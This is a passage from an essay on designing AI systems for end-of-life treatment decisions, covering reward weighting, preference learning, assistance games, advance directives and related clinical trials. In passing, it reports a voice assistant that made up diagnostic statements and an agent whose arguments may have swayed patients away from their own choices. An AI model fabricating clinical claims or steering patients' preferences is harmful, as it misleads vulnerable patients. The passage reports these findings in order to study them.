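Another approach is to compute the full set of efficient trade-offs, known as the Pareto front. An option is on the front if no other option is at least as good on every outcome and better on one. Marsh's doctor could show her those options with the chances for each outcome, and she could pick one without having to give a number. Zhao recommends reporting the front when people disagree about how to combine the outcomes.

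A weighted formula like Marsh's cannot select every option on the front, whatever weights it uses. Suppose radiotherapy would give her a 42% chance of being alive in a year and a 22% chance of living at home.

| Option | Alive | At home | Score, w = 0.2 | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 50% | 15% | 0.22 | 0.325 | 0.43 |
| Radiotherapy | 42% | 22% | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
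| No treatment | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.325 | 0.34 |

Neither alternative beats radiotherapy on both outcomes, so radiotherapy is on the Pareto front, but no value of w gives it the highest score. On a graph of the two outcomes, it lies slightly below the straight line between surgery and no treatment, and a weighted sum never selects a point below that line. Penalties can miss the best option in the same way. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, no penalty leads to the best solution within the limit, because every penalty produces a solution that either breaks the limit or stays further within it than necessary and does much worse on the main objective.

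Marsh might want radiotherapy if she insisted on at least a 40% chance of being alive and then wanted the best possible chance of living at home. She could express that preference with a limit but not with a weight. The preference is slightly odd, though, because nothing special happens at 40%. In the standard theory of rational choice, people multiply the value they place on each possible result by its probability, as her formula does. Tossing a coin between surgery and no treatment would also give her better odds than radiotherapy on both outcomes, with a 42.5% chance of being alive and a 22.5% chance of living at home. Hayes and colleagues note that such random mixtures can fill the gaps between options, but they expect patients to object to having their medicines chosen at random.

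The limits of linear weights matter more for outcomes that come in degrees, such as months of life. Suppose one treatment gives half of patients 24 months and the other half none, an average of 12. A second gives everyone 10 months. A system that maximises average months picks the first. If Marsh mainly wants to attend her granddaughter's wedding in eight months, the second is much better for her, because the first gives her only a 50% chance of being there.

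The order of the calculation also matters. Both averages are longer than eight months, so a system that checked Marsh's goal against them would rate the treatments the same. Hayes and colleagues recommend that, for a patient who may have only one chance to choose, the system should value each possible result first and then average those values. Many standard learning methods can't do this because they add up rewards step by step, whereas the value of another month to Marsh depends on how many she has already had.

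### Can one number carry several aims?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that maximising a single reward could produce most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence, such as perception, language and social skill. Their best example is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a game of Go and −1 for losing. It discovered new opening sequences and learned to balance attack and defence without being rewarded for either. They argue that a single reward can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk, and that it can come from people, for instance through questionnaires.

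Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that intelligent systems should keep a separate reward for each objective. They agree that one number is enough for some abilities, such as learning and imitation, but object that linear weights miss some efficient trade-offs and that no single number can represent a lexicographic order. If survival always comes first, even weighting it 1,000 times as heavily as independence fails, because a gain in independence can still outweigh a small enough gain in survival.

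Vamplew and colleagues also have practical objections. A system that has observed only a total has no basis for adapting when people's priorities change, whereas one that has learned about each objective separately can adapt almost at once. Separate rewards also make mistakes easier to diagnose. If Marsh's doctor disagrees with a recommendation, he can check whether the system misjudged her chances or gave the wrong weight to living at home. Vamplew and colleagues expect people to get the objectives wrong at first, so they propose that someone repeatedly review the results and adjust the priorities, the predictions or the list of objectives.

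The two papers partly address different questions. Silver and colleagues want to explain where intelligence comes from, and they suggest that the choice of reward may not matter much for that because many different rewards would require similar abilities. The choice matters a great deal to Marsh, because two equally capable systems could give her opposite advice if one were rewarded for her survival and the other for her living at home.

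Silver and colleagues are right that one number can represent several aims in many single decisions, including Marsh's once she has chosen a weight. But nobody can recover the separate outcomes from her scores. Someone who knew only that the no-surgery option had scored 0.31 could not work out its score for a patient with w = 0.8. The best practical reason to keep outcomes separate is that developers can then leave the weights unset until there is a patient to ask.

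### Recent tests of adjustable systems

Researchers have begun to build medical systems with adjustable weights, but the weights do not always concern what patients want. Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, trained three such systems on intensive care records and compared them with three conventional ones. The two objectives were survival and a shorter stay, and they describe length of stay as a burden on hospital resources. A doctor could reduce the weight on length of stay, but there is no weight for a patient's preference to be at home.

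The results were also mixed. Bansal and Sharma used old records to estimate each system's performance in two ways, at 11 settings of the weights. By one method, their best adjustable system scored highest at the five settings that gave survival more than half the weight, but those scores were very uncertain. With all the weight on survival, it scored 0.913 with a confidence interval 0.621 wide, while a conventional system scored 0.883 with an interval only 0.005 wide. By the other method, the same adjustable system led at seven settings, but a conventional one did better at the three that gave survival the most weight. By this method, the other two adjustable systems scored below every conventional one at all 11 settings. Bansal and Sharma consider the approach promising, but these scores do not show that it would improve care.

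Zhong and Wang's *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026) comes closer to what Marsh needs. Patients fill in a questionnaire, and a statistical model turns their answers into a weight between 0 and 1 for a treatment's effectiveness. The rest, up to 1, goes to avoiding its side effects. The method then builds a decision tree for each stage of treatment, working backwards from the last, so that each choice takes later ones into account.

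The weight a person gives to each outcome can change over time. Zhong and Wang imagine a student with epilepsy who accepts a higher risk of seizures and gives up driving to keep a clear head for his studies. When he later moves to the suburbs and needs to drive, he reverses his choice. A system with a fixed weight would serve him badly either before or after the move.

Zhong and Wang tested the method only in simulations. It also assumes that, among patients with the same history and answers, underlying preferences are unrelated to which treatment they received or how well it would work. That could be false if doctors, in talking with patients, learned about preferences that the questionnaire missed. Small errors in the weight may do little harm, though. If Marsh's true w is 0.45 and the model estimates 0.55, it recommends the wrong option, but by her own weight she loses only 0.015. If her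 true w is 0.2, she loses 0.09 with the same estimate.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) also gives each person a set of linear weights, inferred from behaviour in simulations of firefighting and route choice. Like Zhong and Wang's method, this one would therefore miss the trade-offs that linear weights can't reach.

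Designers can combine these methods. If Marsh had a w of 0.8 and refused ventilation, a system that used only her weights would choose surgery, and so would one that used a survival reward with a penalty of 20. A system that first ruled out ventilation and then applied her weights would respect both preferences.

| Design | What it needs to know | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
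| Individual weights | How much each outcome matters to her | The best weighted score, if the predictions are right | Someone else sets the weights, or they omit an outcome she cares about |
| QALYs | Average public ratings of health states | The most QALYs at those ratings | She differs from the average |
| Penalty for refused treatment | A number for how bad a breach is | Nothing beyond a lower score for each breach | A large enough benefit outweighs it |
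| Exclusion or strict priority | Exactly what she refuses, and when | The system never chooses what she refused | It reads the refusal too broadly or too narrowly |
| Average limit | An acceptable rate of breaches | A low overall rate, if new patients resemble the old ones | The breaches fall on the few who refused |
| Weights as an input | Her current weights, and data on every relevant outcome | Advice can change without retraining | Her weights are wrong, or the data include few patients treated for her goals |
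| Full set of trade-offs | Predictions for each outcome separately | She can see every efficient option, if the predictions are right | There are too many options to compare, or she cannot choose |

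## Learning preferences from behaviour, and asking when unsure

A system that ranks treatments by Edith Marsh's own weights needs a way to learn them. Few patients could say that their w is 0.2, but most could say which of two results they would prefer. Developers often train AI systems on choices like these.

### Rewards from comparisons

The usual method assumes that every option has a hidden reward, u, and that a person picks option a over option b with probability

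exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. If the two rewards are equal, she picks each half the time. If a's reward is 1 higher, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, 88%. Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Chatbot developers do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a model learns rewards from their choices, and the chatbot then learns to give answers with high rewards.

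The formula can be fitted to anyone's comparisons, so the result depends on who makes them. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model's judgments to build a richer objective than survival. The model read the discharge summaries from 25,370 intensive care stays in Boston and scored each stay from 1 to 5. The researchers paired higher-scoring stays with lower-scoring ones and treated each pair as a preference. They then fitted a reward for every four-hour step of treatment so that the higher-scoring stay in each pair would have the higher total.

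Patients who died scored 1 or 2 and survivors scored 3 to 5, so any survivor outranked anyone who died. According to the model's instructions, hospice, comfort care or a DNR order with a plan not to escalate treatment "strongly favors Score 3". That score, the lowest for a survivor, also covers people who leave hospital permanently dependent on a ventilator. Patients who received the hospice care they chose therefore counted as poor results, and those who died in hospital under the comfort care they had asked for counted as worse ones.

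The scale improves on survival alone because it rates survivors higher when they recover well. The learned reward correlated at 0.59 with how well patients were functioning at discharge, judged by where they were discharged to, compared with 0.41 for a survival reward. Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries, and the model agreed with them about as closely as they agreed with one another. But the clinicians used the same scale, so their agreement is little evidence of how the patients would have ranked the same stays.

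### Pooling people who disagree

Even if patients made the comparisons, developers would usually pool their answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data, including who made each choice. They prove that with hidden context, the learned rewards rank options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that people prefer it to another option.

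With only two options, the majority's choice wins. Suppose that of 100 patients with Marsh's odds, 60 have a w of 0.6 and 40 have a w of 0.1.

| Patients | w | Surgery | No surgery | Gain from surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.185 | 0.305 | −0.12 |

Sixty of the 100 patients choose surgery, so surgery gets the higher reward. But operating on everyone would leave patients worse off by 0.03 on average, because each patient in the minority loses four times as much as each patient in the majority gains. The Bradley–Terry model treats the 60–40 split as the inconsistent choices of one patient who slightly favours surgery, although every patient has a firm preference.

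Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly benefits the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

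Collecting more comparisons would not solve this, because a comparison records which option a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The pooled ranking does match the ranking by average benefit if people's differences act like the same random noise on every option. That is unlikely for medical treatments, since patients probably disagree far more about ventilators than about antibiotics. A Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who prefers no treatment but fears that radiotherapy will outrank it can help her favourite by ranking radiotherapy last.

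The researchers' remedy is to learn a range of possible rewards for each option instead of a single number. They tested it on chatbot data in which some people had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without telling the system which standard each person had used. The ranges were much wider, relative to the differences between answers, than when the system learned from either group alone. When the system judged answers by the low end of their range, it preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 13% of trick prompts, compared with 25% under ordinary training.

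In a hospital, staff could infer from a wide range that patients disagree about a treatment, but not what Marsh thinks of it, so the system would still need evidence about her.

### When inaction looks like consent

One possible source is her behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from a person's actions what reward she seems to be pursuing. The standard version assumes that she acts optimally, or nearly so, for her own goals, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

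That assumption fails badly under a default. Suppose 100 patients enter a hospital where full code is the default, and 10 of them get a DNR order. If every patient acted on her wishes, then 90 wanted resuscitation. But the record would be the same if 50 patients did not want it and only one in five of them got an order. To tell these cases apart, the system would need data on how often patients who don't want resuscitation stay silent, which the record doesn't contain.

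Some versions of the method allow for mistakes by assuming that people usually choose well but sometimes err at random. When there is a default, errors aren't random, because nearly all of them favour the default. In the Californian nursing homes, residents without a POLST used hospitals about as much as those whose form ordered full treatment. A system trained on those records could easily assign both groups the same preferences.

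Much of the behaviour in medical records, such as the choice of dose, is also the doctor's rather than the patient's. Tan and colleagues note that doctors' decisions vary with expertise and hospital protocol, so treating them as optimal often misrepresents even what doctors want.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a different arrangement, now usually called an assistance game. The two players, a person and an AI system, both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The system starts with a probability for each thing she might want and revises those probabilities from what she says and does. Its aim throughout is to do well by her standards. If it sees her making coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

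The person has a reason to teach the system, since both players gain when it understands her. In the researchers' example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But if she did that with the robot watching, it would infer that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

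A system built to assume that she was simply doing what was best for her at each step would misinterpret this. Patients, too, may describe their wishes more strongly or more simply than they feel them so that a busy doctor understands.

In theory, the pair's best policy depends only on the current situation and on what the system believes about her, but finding that policy is still hard. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that earlier experiments mostly used small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible reward settings, and extends the approach to an environment with roughly 10^400 possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies pairs who interact repeatedly. It gives efficient methods that, over time, approach at least 63% of the best joint policy's reward, and proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption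 in computer science is false.

### What a question is worth

An assistance game gives the system a reason to ask. Suppose Marsh's doctor thinks her w is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8.

| Approach | If w = 0.2 | If w = 0.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate without asking | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.325 |
| Don't operate, without asking | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.325 |
| Ask, then choose | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

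Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a system with no chance to learn more should act on its average estimate. Here that estimate is 0.5, where surgery and no surgery tie. Asking first raises the average score by 0.045, so it is worthwhile if the burden on her is smaller than that. On her scale, 0.045 equals a rise of 4.5 percentage points in her chance of a year alive at home rather than dead. A half-hour conversation would rarely burden her that much.

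The gain comes entirely from the chance that her answer changes the decision. If the doctor knew that w was either 0.6 or 0.8, surgery would be better in both cases and asking would add nothing to this choice. If he were 90% sure that it was 0.2, asking would add only 0.009. A system that maximises survival is in effect certain that w is 1, so its objective never gives it a reason to ask about her wishes.

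Asking is sometimes impossible, harmful or unwelcome. A patient whose heart has stopped cannot answer, and one who is struggling to breathe may lose time she needs by answering. Many seriously ill patients in the SUPPORT study did not want to discuss resuscitation. Each extra question also needs a good reason, because a system that asked about every outcome before every decision would wear people out.

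The gain also shrinks if the doctor misunderstands her answer. If this happens with probability e, the gain is 0.045 × (1 − 2e), which is 0.027 when one answer in five is misread and zero when half are. This assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction. But Halpern and colleagues' pre-marked forms shifted patients' answers towards whichever option was marked, and repeating a slanted question would not correct the slant.

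More seriously, a system can become confident for bad reasons. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that Marsh wants resuscitation, and assumes that if she didn't, there would be an even chance of her saying so at any given appointment. After five appointments at which nobody raises the subject, it will put the probability at 97%. Those appointments gave it no real evidence of her wishes, but it will now calculate that there is little value in asking her.

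The system's list of possible preferences may also be incomplete. Perhaps Marsh refuses surgery because she dreads becoming a burden on her daughter. A system whose list includes only survival and living at home would infer that she puts little weight on survival, and might later advise against a treatment that would burden nobody. More observations of the same kind would increase its confidence in the wrong explanation.

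In a simulation of a robot learning from a person's movements, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational the robot expected the person to be. The robot did best when it expected sensible but imperfect behaviour. It learned nothing from watching when it expected random behaviour, and it did worse when it expected perfection because it couldn't distinguish between the many goals that would have produced the same perfect path. Designers can apply the same caution by making the system allow for the chance that its picture of the patient is wrong, and by requiring it to ask directly before doing anything irreversible.

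### Prompting doctors to ask

Researchers have tested something close to this in medicine, using a computer to determine when a doctor should ask. A serious illness conversation is a structured talk about how a patient understands her illness and what matters most to her. Most people with cancer die with no such conversation on record, partly because oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within 6 to 12 months.

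*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial at nine cancer clinics of the University of Pennsylvania, with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. All the clinics began with usual care and switched to the new system in random order, a few every four weeks. An algorithm used patients' records to predict their risk of dying within 180 days. Each week, clinicians received an email showing how many conversations about serious illness they had held with patients and how that compared with their colleagues' numbers. They also received a list of up to six patients due the following week who had the highest predicted risk, if it was at least 10%. On the morning of each appointment, a text message reminded them to consider a conversation, unless they had opted out.

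*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed the trial for 40 weeks, by which time it covered 20,506 patients.

| Appointments with a recorded conversation | Usual care | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients, first report | 3.6% | 15.2% |
| High-risk patients, 40 weeks | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| All patients, first report | 1.3% | 4.6% |
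| All patients, 40 weeks | 1.3% | 4.4% |

The increase lasted, and it extended to patients the algorithm had not flagged, perhaps because doctors had got into the habit of thinking about prognosis. Even so, more than 86% of high-risk appointments passed without a recorded conversation, partly because the trial left out patients who had already had one.

The effect on later care was much smaller. Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or a similar drug treatment in their last 14 days was 10.4% under usual care and 7.5% with the prompts. Other results barely differed:

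| Patients who died | Usual care | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Enrolled in hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% |

The drop in late drug treatment was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. Only 24 patients in the usual-care group had such treatment. The raw figures give an odds ratio of about 0.70, while the published ratio, adjusted for clinic and time period, is 0.25. Much of the apparent effect therefore comes from the adjustment.

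Also, less chemotherapy near death is an improvement only for patients who did not want it. Manz and colleagues did not measure whether treatment matched what patients had told their doctors, or how patients felt. A conversation that confirms a patient's wish for every possible treatment is as successful as one that leads to hospice, but it would look like a failure on the study's measures.

A high risk of death is also an imperfect sign that a question is worth asking, because the value of the answer depends on whether it can change a decision. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* found only a marginal improvement from combining prompts to clinicians and patients in a trial of 4,450 high-risk patients. HealthDay (2026) reports that in a more recent trial, Manz and other researchers instead identified patients at five clinics who were about to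 start a treatment associated with a poor prognosis, when their answers could still affect the choice. Prompting both clinicians and patients increased the number of conversations.

### AI systems that hold the conversation

Prompts don't give doctors more time. Emergency department clinicians spend about 16 minutes in direct contact with a patient, but a standard guide to serious illness conversations often takes more than 20. Researchers first tried a shorter, clinician-led version called ED GOAL. Ouchi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Serious Illness Conversations in the Emergency Department for Older Adults*, tested it in a randomised trial that measured patients' engagement in planning and the conversations their clinicians later recorded.

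*Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* (Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant, ED GOAL-AI, that conducts these conversations. It runs on a small language model trained on 500 synthetic conversations. It asks five questions, beginning with what a good day looks like and ending with what would matter most if time became short. It may ask for clarification but must not discuss diagnosis, prognosis or treatment.

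Fifty-five emergency patients with an average age of 74 tried the assistant, and 49 finished, taking four and a half minutes on average. All but three called it completely respectful. On a five-point scale of feeling heard and understood, they gave the assistant 4.25 and their doctors 4.49, a difference that was not statistically significant in this small group. But the assistant once made up diagnostic statements, and in two conversations it got stuck repeating a question. When some patients became tearful, it told them "I completely understand", which doctors learn not to say.

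The study had no comparison group, and 35 of the patients qualified by age rather than serious illness. Rahman and colleagues measured whether patients would talk to the assistant, not whether it identified their goals correctly or whether their answers affected their treatment. They showed that the burden of asking can be low, but the error rate, e, remains unknown.

Other systems help people plan before a crisis. *PreCare* (2025) describes AI assistants, designed with professionals in the field, that help people explore their values, learn about their options and become more confident in their decisions. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) let 15 adults train an AI agent to make CPR decisions for them. Each person entered their goals and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable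 infection to the last weeks of life. In each, they made their own choice, saw the agent's recommendation and reasons, and gave it feedback.

Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but in nine of those they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after reading the agent's reasons. The agent matched people's original choices in 56 cases (75%). Recommending CPR for everyone in the two scenarios with the best prognosis, and for no one in the others, would have matched 53.

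The agent's reasons may have helped those participants see what they really wanted, or a fluent argument may have talked them out of it. Sim and colleagues describe the influence as running in both directions. Agreement after the fact is therefore a poor measure of success for a system meant to find out what someone wants, and recording people's choices before they see any advice, as this study did, is a sensible precaution.

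Yu, He and colleagues (2026) study this influence directly in *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences*, a randomised trial among emergency patients with advanced cancer. Most systems already in clinical use keep a person in the conversation. The review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* found six studies of communication and record-keeping that reached real clinics, including programmes like the one in Pennsylvania, where the algorithm only suggests whom to ask.

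## When a stated preference should not settle the matter

A system that asks Edith Marsh what she wants and understands her answer may still have reason to hesitate before acting on it. She may have misunderstood the operation, she may have refused it five years ago when she was well, or her daughter may have answered for her. These doubts are reasonable, but most are reasons to ask again or ask someone else, and few are reasons to default to maximizing her chance of survival.

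### Choices made on paper

*Enough* (Fagerlin and Schneider, 2004) argues that the living will has failed. It accepts for the sake of argument that people should control their treatment after they lose capacity, but denies that a document can give them that control. For a living will to work, people would have to write one, know what they will want, express it clearly and get the document to the hospital, where someone would have to read it correctly and obey it. At the time, about 18% of Americans had one.

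Better records could reduce the number of lost forms, but people often don't know what they will want, and that is harder to fix. In one study that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, 201 older people considered the same treatment under different descriptions. They accepted it 12% of the time when the description was negative, 18% when it used the wording of an existing directive and 30% when it was positive. Of the 201, 77% changed their minds at least once. Doctors do little to help. When researchers recorded experienced doctors discussing directives with patients, the median conversation lasted 5.6 minutes, and the doctor talked for 3.9 of them. When Schneider asked people what their own living wills said, they usually answered only that they didn't want to be a vegetable.

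Many patients also don't want a document to decide. In the SUPPORT study, 78% of patients preferred to leave the final decision about resuscitation to their family and doctor rather than have their own preferences expressly followed. A system that mechanically applied their old answers would violate that stated preference.

Fagerlin and Schneider recommend a durable power of attorney, because a surrogate knows more at the time of the decision than the patient could have known years before. They would still consider a living will for someone whose medical situation is plain, whose crisis is near and whose preferences are strong and specific. That exception covers some of the most important refusals, such as a patient's decision not to go back on a ventilator.

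*What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (Morrison, Meier and Arnold, 2021) extends the criticism to the whole process of thinking ahead, talking to relatives and doctors, choosing a surrogate and writing wishes down. It lists eight steps that all have to work, from the patient forming a view about hypothetical illnesses to the health system paying for the care she chose. If each step independently worked 90% of the time, all eight would work only 43% of the time.

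Morrison and colleagues also cite reviews covering hundreds of studies, and five large randomised trials, which found that advance care planning did not meaningfully improve whether care matched patients' goals. They describe all five trials as comparing planning with usual care, but the 2020 trial by Halpern's group compared three versions of a directive and had no group without one, so it is weaker evidence than they suggest. They recommend that patients choose a surrogate early and that the remaining effort go into better conversations when a real decision arises. They warn that a directive can replace such conversations, as it did in some overwhelmed hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic.

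Defenders reply that critics judge planning by the wrong results. McMahan, Hickman and Sudore (2024), in *What Clinicians and Researchers Should Know About the Evolving Field*, describe it as preparing patients and surrogates for decisions, with forms as one small part. In the trials they reviewed, planning almost always reduced surrogates' anxiety, depression or grief, and sparing relatives is one of the things patients most want from it. They concede that trials rarely found more goal-concordant care, but blame researchers for trying to reconstruct patients' goals and care from old records. Researchers reported a 50% increase with an online programme that Sudore developed when they asked patients directly whether they were getting the care they preferred. But patients who can answer that question can also speak for themselves, so the result does not show that planning protects those who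 can't.

Later trials have mostly supported the critics on treatment. *Advance Care Planning, End-of-Life Preferences, and Burdensome Care* (Wolff, Scerpella and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 51 primary care practices with 64,915 patients aged 65 or over. Patients at some practices received a blank directive and an invitation to a planning conversation. Among patients with no recorded wishes, 12.0% at these practices had a new document within a year, compared with 6.6% at the others. Yet among seriously ill patients who died, 28.8% at these practices had burdensome procedures such as ventilation or a feeding tube in their last six months, compared with 20.9% at the others.

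These results don't establish that planning caused the extra procedures. Only about one patient in twenty had a planning conversation, too few to explain a gap of 8 percentage points unless such conversations were far more common among the patients who died. The researchers suggest that a campaign focused on paperwork may have replaced deeper talks with the sickest patients. They also didn't know what each patient wanted, so some patients may have welcomed the "burdensome" care.

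Three other trials found more activity than effect:

- At 50 University of California clinics, outreach by health navigators raised the share of seriously ill patients with a directive or POLST to 19.8%, from about 13% with letters alone. Use of health care did not differ, according to *Interventions to Improve Advance Care Planning Documentation in the Electronic Health Record* (2025), though every group received some form of planning.
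- In a trial of 128 nursing homes, 64 had staff trained to lead planning, who held conversations with or about 21% of the residents with dementia there. Hickman, Stump and colleagues (2025), in *Outcomes of a Pragmatic Randomized Clinical Trial of an Advance Care Planning Program*, found 9% fewer hospital transfers from those homes than from the other 64, a difference that could be due to chance.
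- In the emergency department trial by Ouchi and colleagues, the nurse-led conversation led clinicians to record more discussions later but did not significantly increase patients' engagement in planning.

Timing may explain part of this. *Reimagining and rebranding advance care planning* cites a review that found better goal-concordant care only in studies of people about to die, whose choices were no longer hypothetical.

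The criticism weakens the case for urging every healthy adult to fill in a form, but it does much less to justify treating someone who knew her illness, understood the treatment and refused it. If a patient's document is unreliable, that is a reason to consult her surrogate before assuming that she wants to be kept alive no matter what.

### Preferences that change

A patient may have fully understood her choice but changed her mind since. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a meta-analysis of 11 studies in which 71% of preferences about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same (range 57% to 89%). The 71% overstates how stable preferences are, because some people would repeat an answer by chance. If each person had a 70% chance of refusing a treatment at each interview, whatever they had said before, 58% would give the same answer twice.

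This affects the threshold rule on resuscitation. If a wrongly permitted death is nine times as bad as an unwanted attempt, the rule overrides a DNR order when the chance that the refusal has lapsed is above 10%. It would therefore override an old order if 29% of refusals had lapsed. But if the main harm is the attempt itself and only one attempt in five succeeds, the threshold rises to 36% and the order would stand.

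*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 24 studies with usable figures and found that preferences were steadier among seriously ill people than among healthier older adults. Refusals of treatment were also generally steadier than requests for it. A dying patient's refusal is therefore more reliable than the 71% average.

POLST forms show a similar pattern. Zive, Jimenez and colleagues (2019), in *Changes Over Time in the Oregon Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment Registry*, note that most people who complete more than one form move towards less treatment as death approaches. Their own study compared the last forms of people who died in 2010–2011 with those of people who died in 2015–2016. The share ordering CPR rose from 7.5% to 12.8%, and the median time between form and death grew from 5 weeks to 21. Perhaps more people who wanted full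 treatment had begun using the form. But some of the later group may have asked for CPR while fairly well and never revised the order. Following it would then have given them more treatment than they wanted by that point.

Some changes in preference are temporary. Fagerlin and Schneider describe a study in which people's desire for life-sustaining treatment fell after a hospital stay and returned almost to its earlier level within three to six months. A patient who refuses treatment in the worst week of an illness may deserve a second conversation, if their condition allows it.

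People also tend to underestimate how well they would cope with disability. In a 1994 survey by Gerhart and colleagues, 18% of emergency care providers thought they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, while 92% of people with such an injury said they were. Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Of the 65 whose answers they could use, 47 described themselves as happy. Such surveys miss people who died or did not reply, and the unhappiest may be among them. More than half of the locked-in respondents did not want resuscitation if their hearts stopped, so being content doesn't imply wanting every treatment.

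Marsh should hear this before she decides. If her weight of 0.2 rests on a belief that nobody in a nursing home enjoys life, better information might raise it above 0.5, and she would then choose surgery. But a surgeon can't raise it for her based on an average. If she hears the evidence and still prefers to stay at home, the objection no longer counts against her preference. As long as she has capacity, staff can ask her whether she has changed her mind rather than estimate it.

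### Margo's two selves

Asking again doesn't work if the patient can no longer make the decision and her present contentment conflicts with her earlier instructions. The standard example is Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described in 1991. She painted the same picture every day, turned the pages of mystery novels without following them, and seemed to him one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines that she had signed a document years earlier refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. The question is whether doctors should treat her if she now gets pneumonia.

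Dworkin thinks Margo's present preferences should not settle the matter. He distinguishes experiential interests, in enjoying things and avoiding pain, from critical interests, in living the kind of life one believes to be good. Margo still has experiential interests in her painting and her sandwiches. Her critical interests come from the time when she could judge her life as a whole, and he thinks they survive her loss of that ability, just as breaking a promise to someone can wrong her even if she never finds out. Autonomy, for Dworkin, is the right to shape a life according to one's own values. Margo can no longer make new decisions of this kind, so respecting her autonomy means respecting the ones she made when she could.

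In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replies that many people take life as it comes and care less about its overall shape than Dworkin supposes. Someone who signs such a document can't know what dementia will be like for her, and the law doesn't require anyone to inform her, though it would before an operation. Unlike a competent patient, Margo can't reconsider. Dresser also raises the possibility that dementia breaks so many psychological connections that the woman who signed has little authority over the woman who now exists. In Dresser's view, doctors and the state owe protection to the patient in front of them, who enjoys her life and would benefit from antibiotics.

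Dresser's point about information is strong, but it applies less to someone who wrote her directive after nursing a parent through dementia. The argument from identity proves too much, because if Margo were a different person, her earlier choice of a surrogate would lapse along with her refusal of care, and her savings would belong to someone else. Dresser's case is better without this argument, because we can owe a contented person care even if she is the same person who once asked not to receive it.

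The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska rejects an assumption the two share, that a patient like Margo has only experiences left to protect. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it. A person who values something thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and may feel pride or shame over how well she lives up to it. She can value something without remembering her life story or planning her future. One of Jaworska's examples is a retired scientist with Alzheimer's disease who took his sessions with a researcher seriously as a project and dismissed his day centre's games as filler. Such a patient has critical interests now, and his carers should help him act on them even if he can't work out how.

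Her argument gives carers a practical test, which is to look for signs that a patient still cares about something in this way. If they find them, an old directive loses much of its authority. The argument does not rule out Dworkin's conclusion for patients who have lost the capacity to value, and it is unclear whether Margo was one of them. People could reduce the uncertainty by stating in a directive whether it should apply even if they seem happy. That would settle what they had meant, though Dresser would still deny that the directive should prevail.

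A designer cannot resolve this disagreement by choosing a weight or constraint for an AI system. Telling the system to follow the latest valid directive means siding with Dworkin, and telling it to maximise the patient's present comfort means siding with Dresser.

### When someone else is speaking

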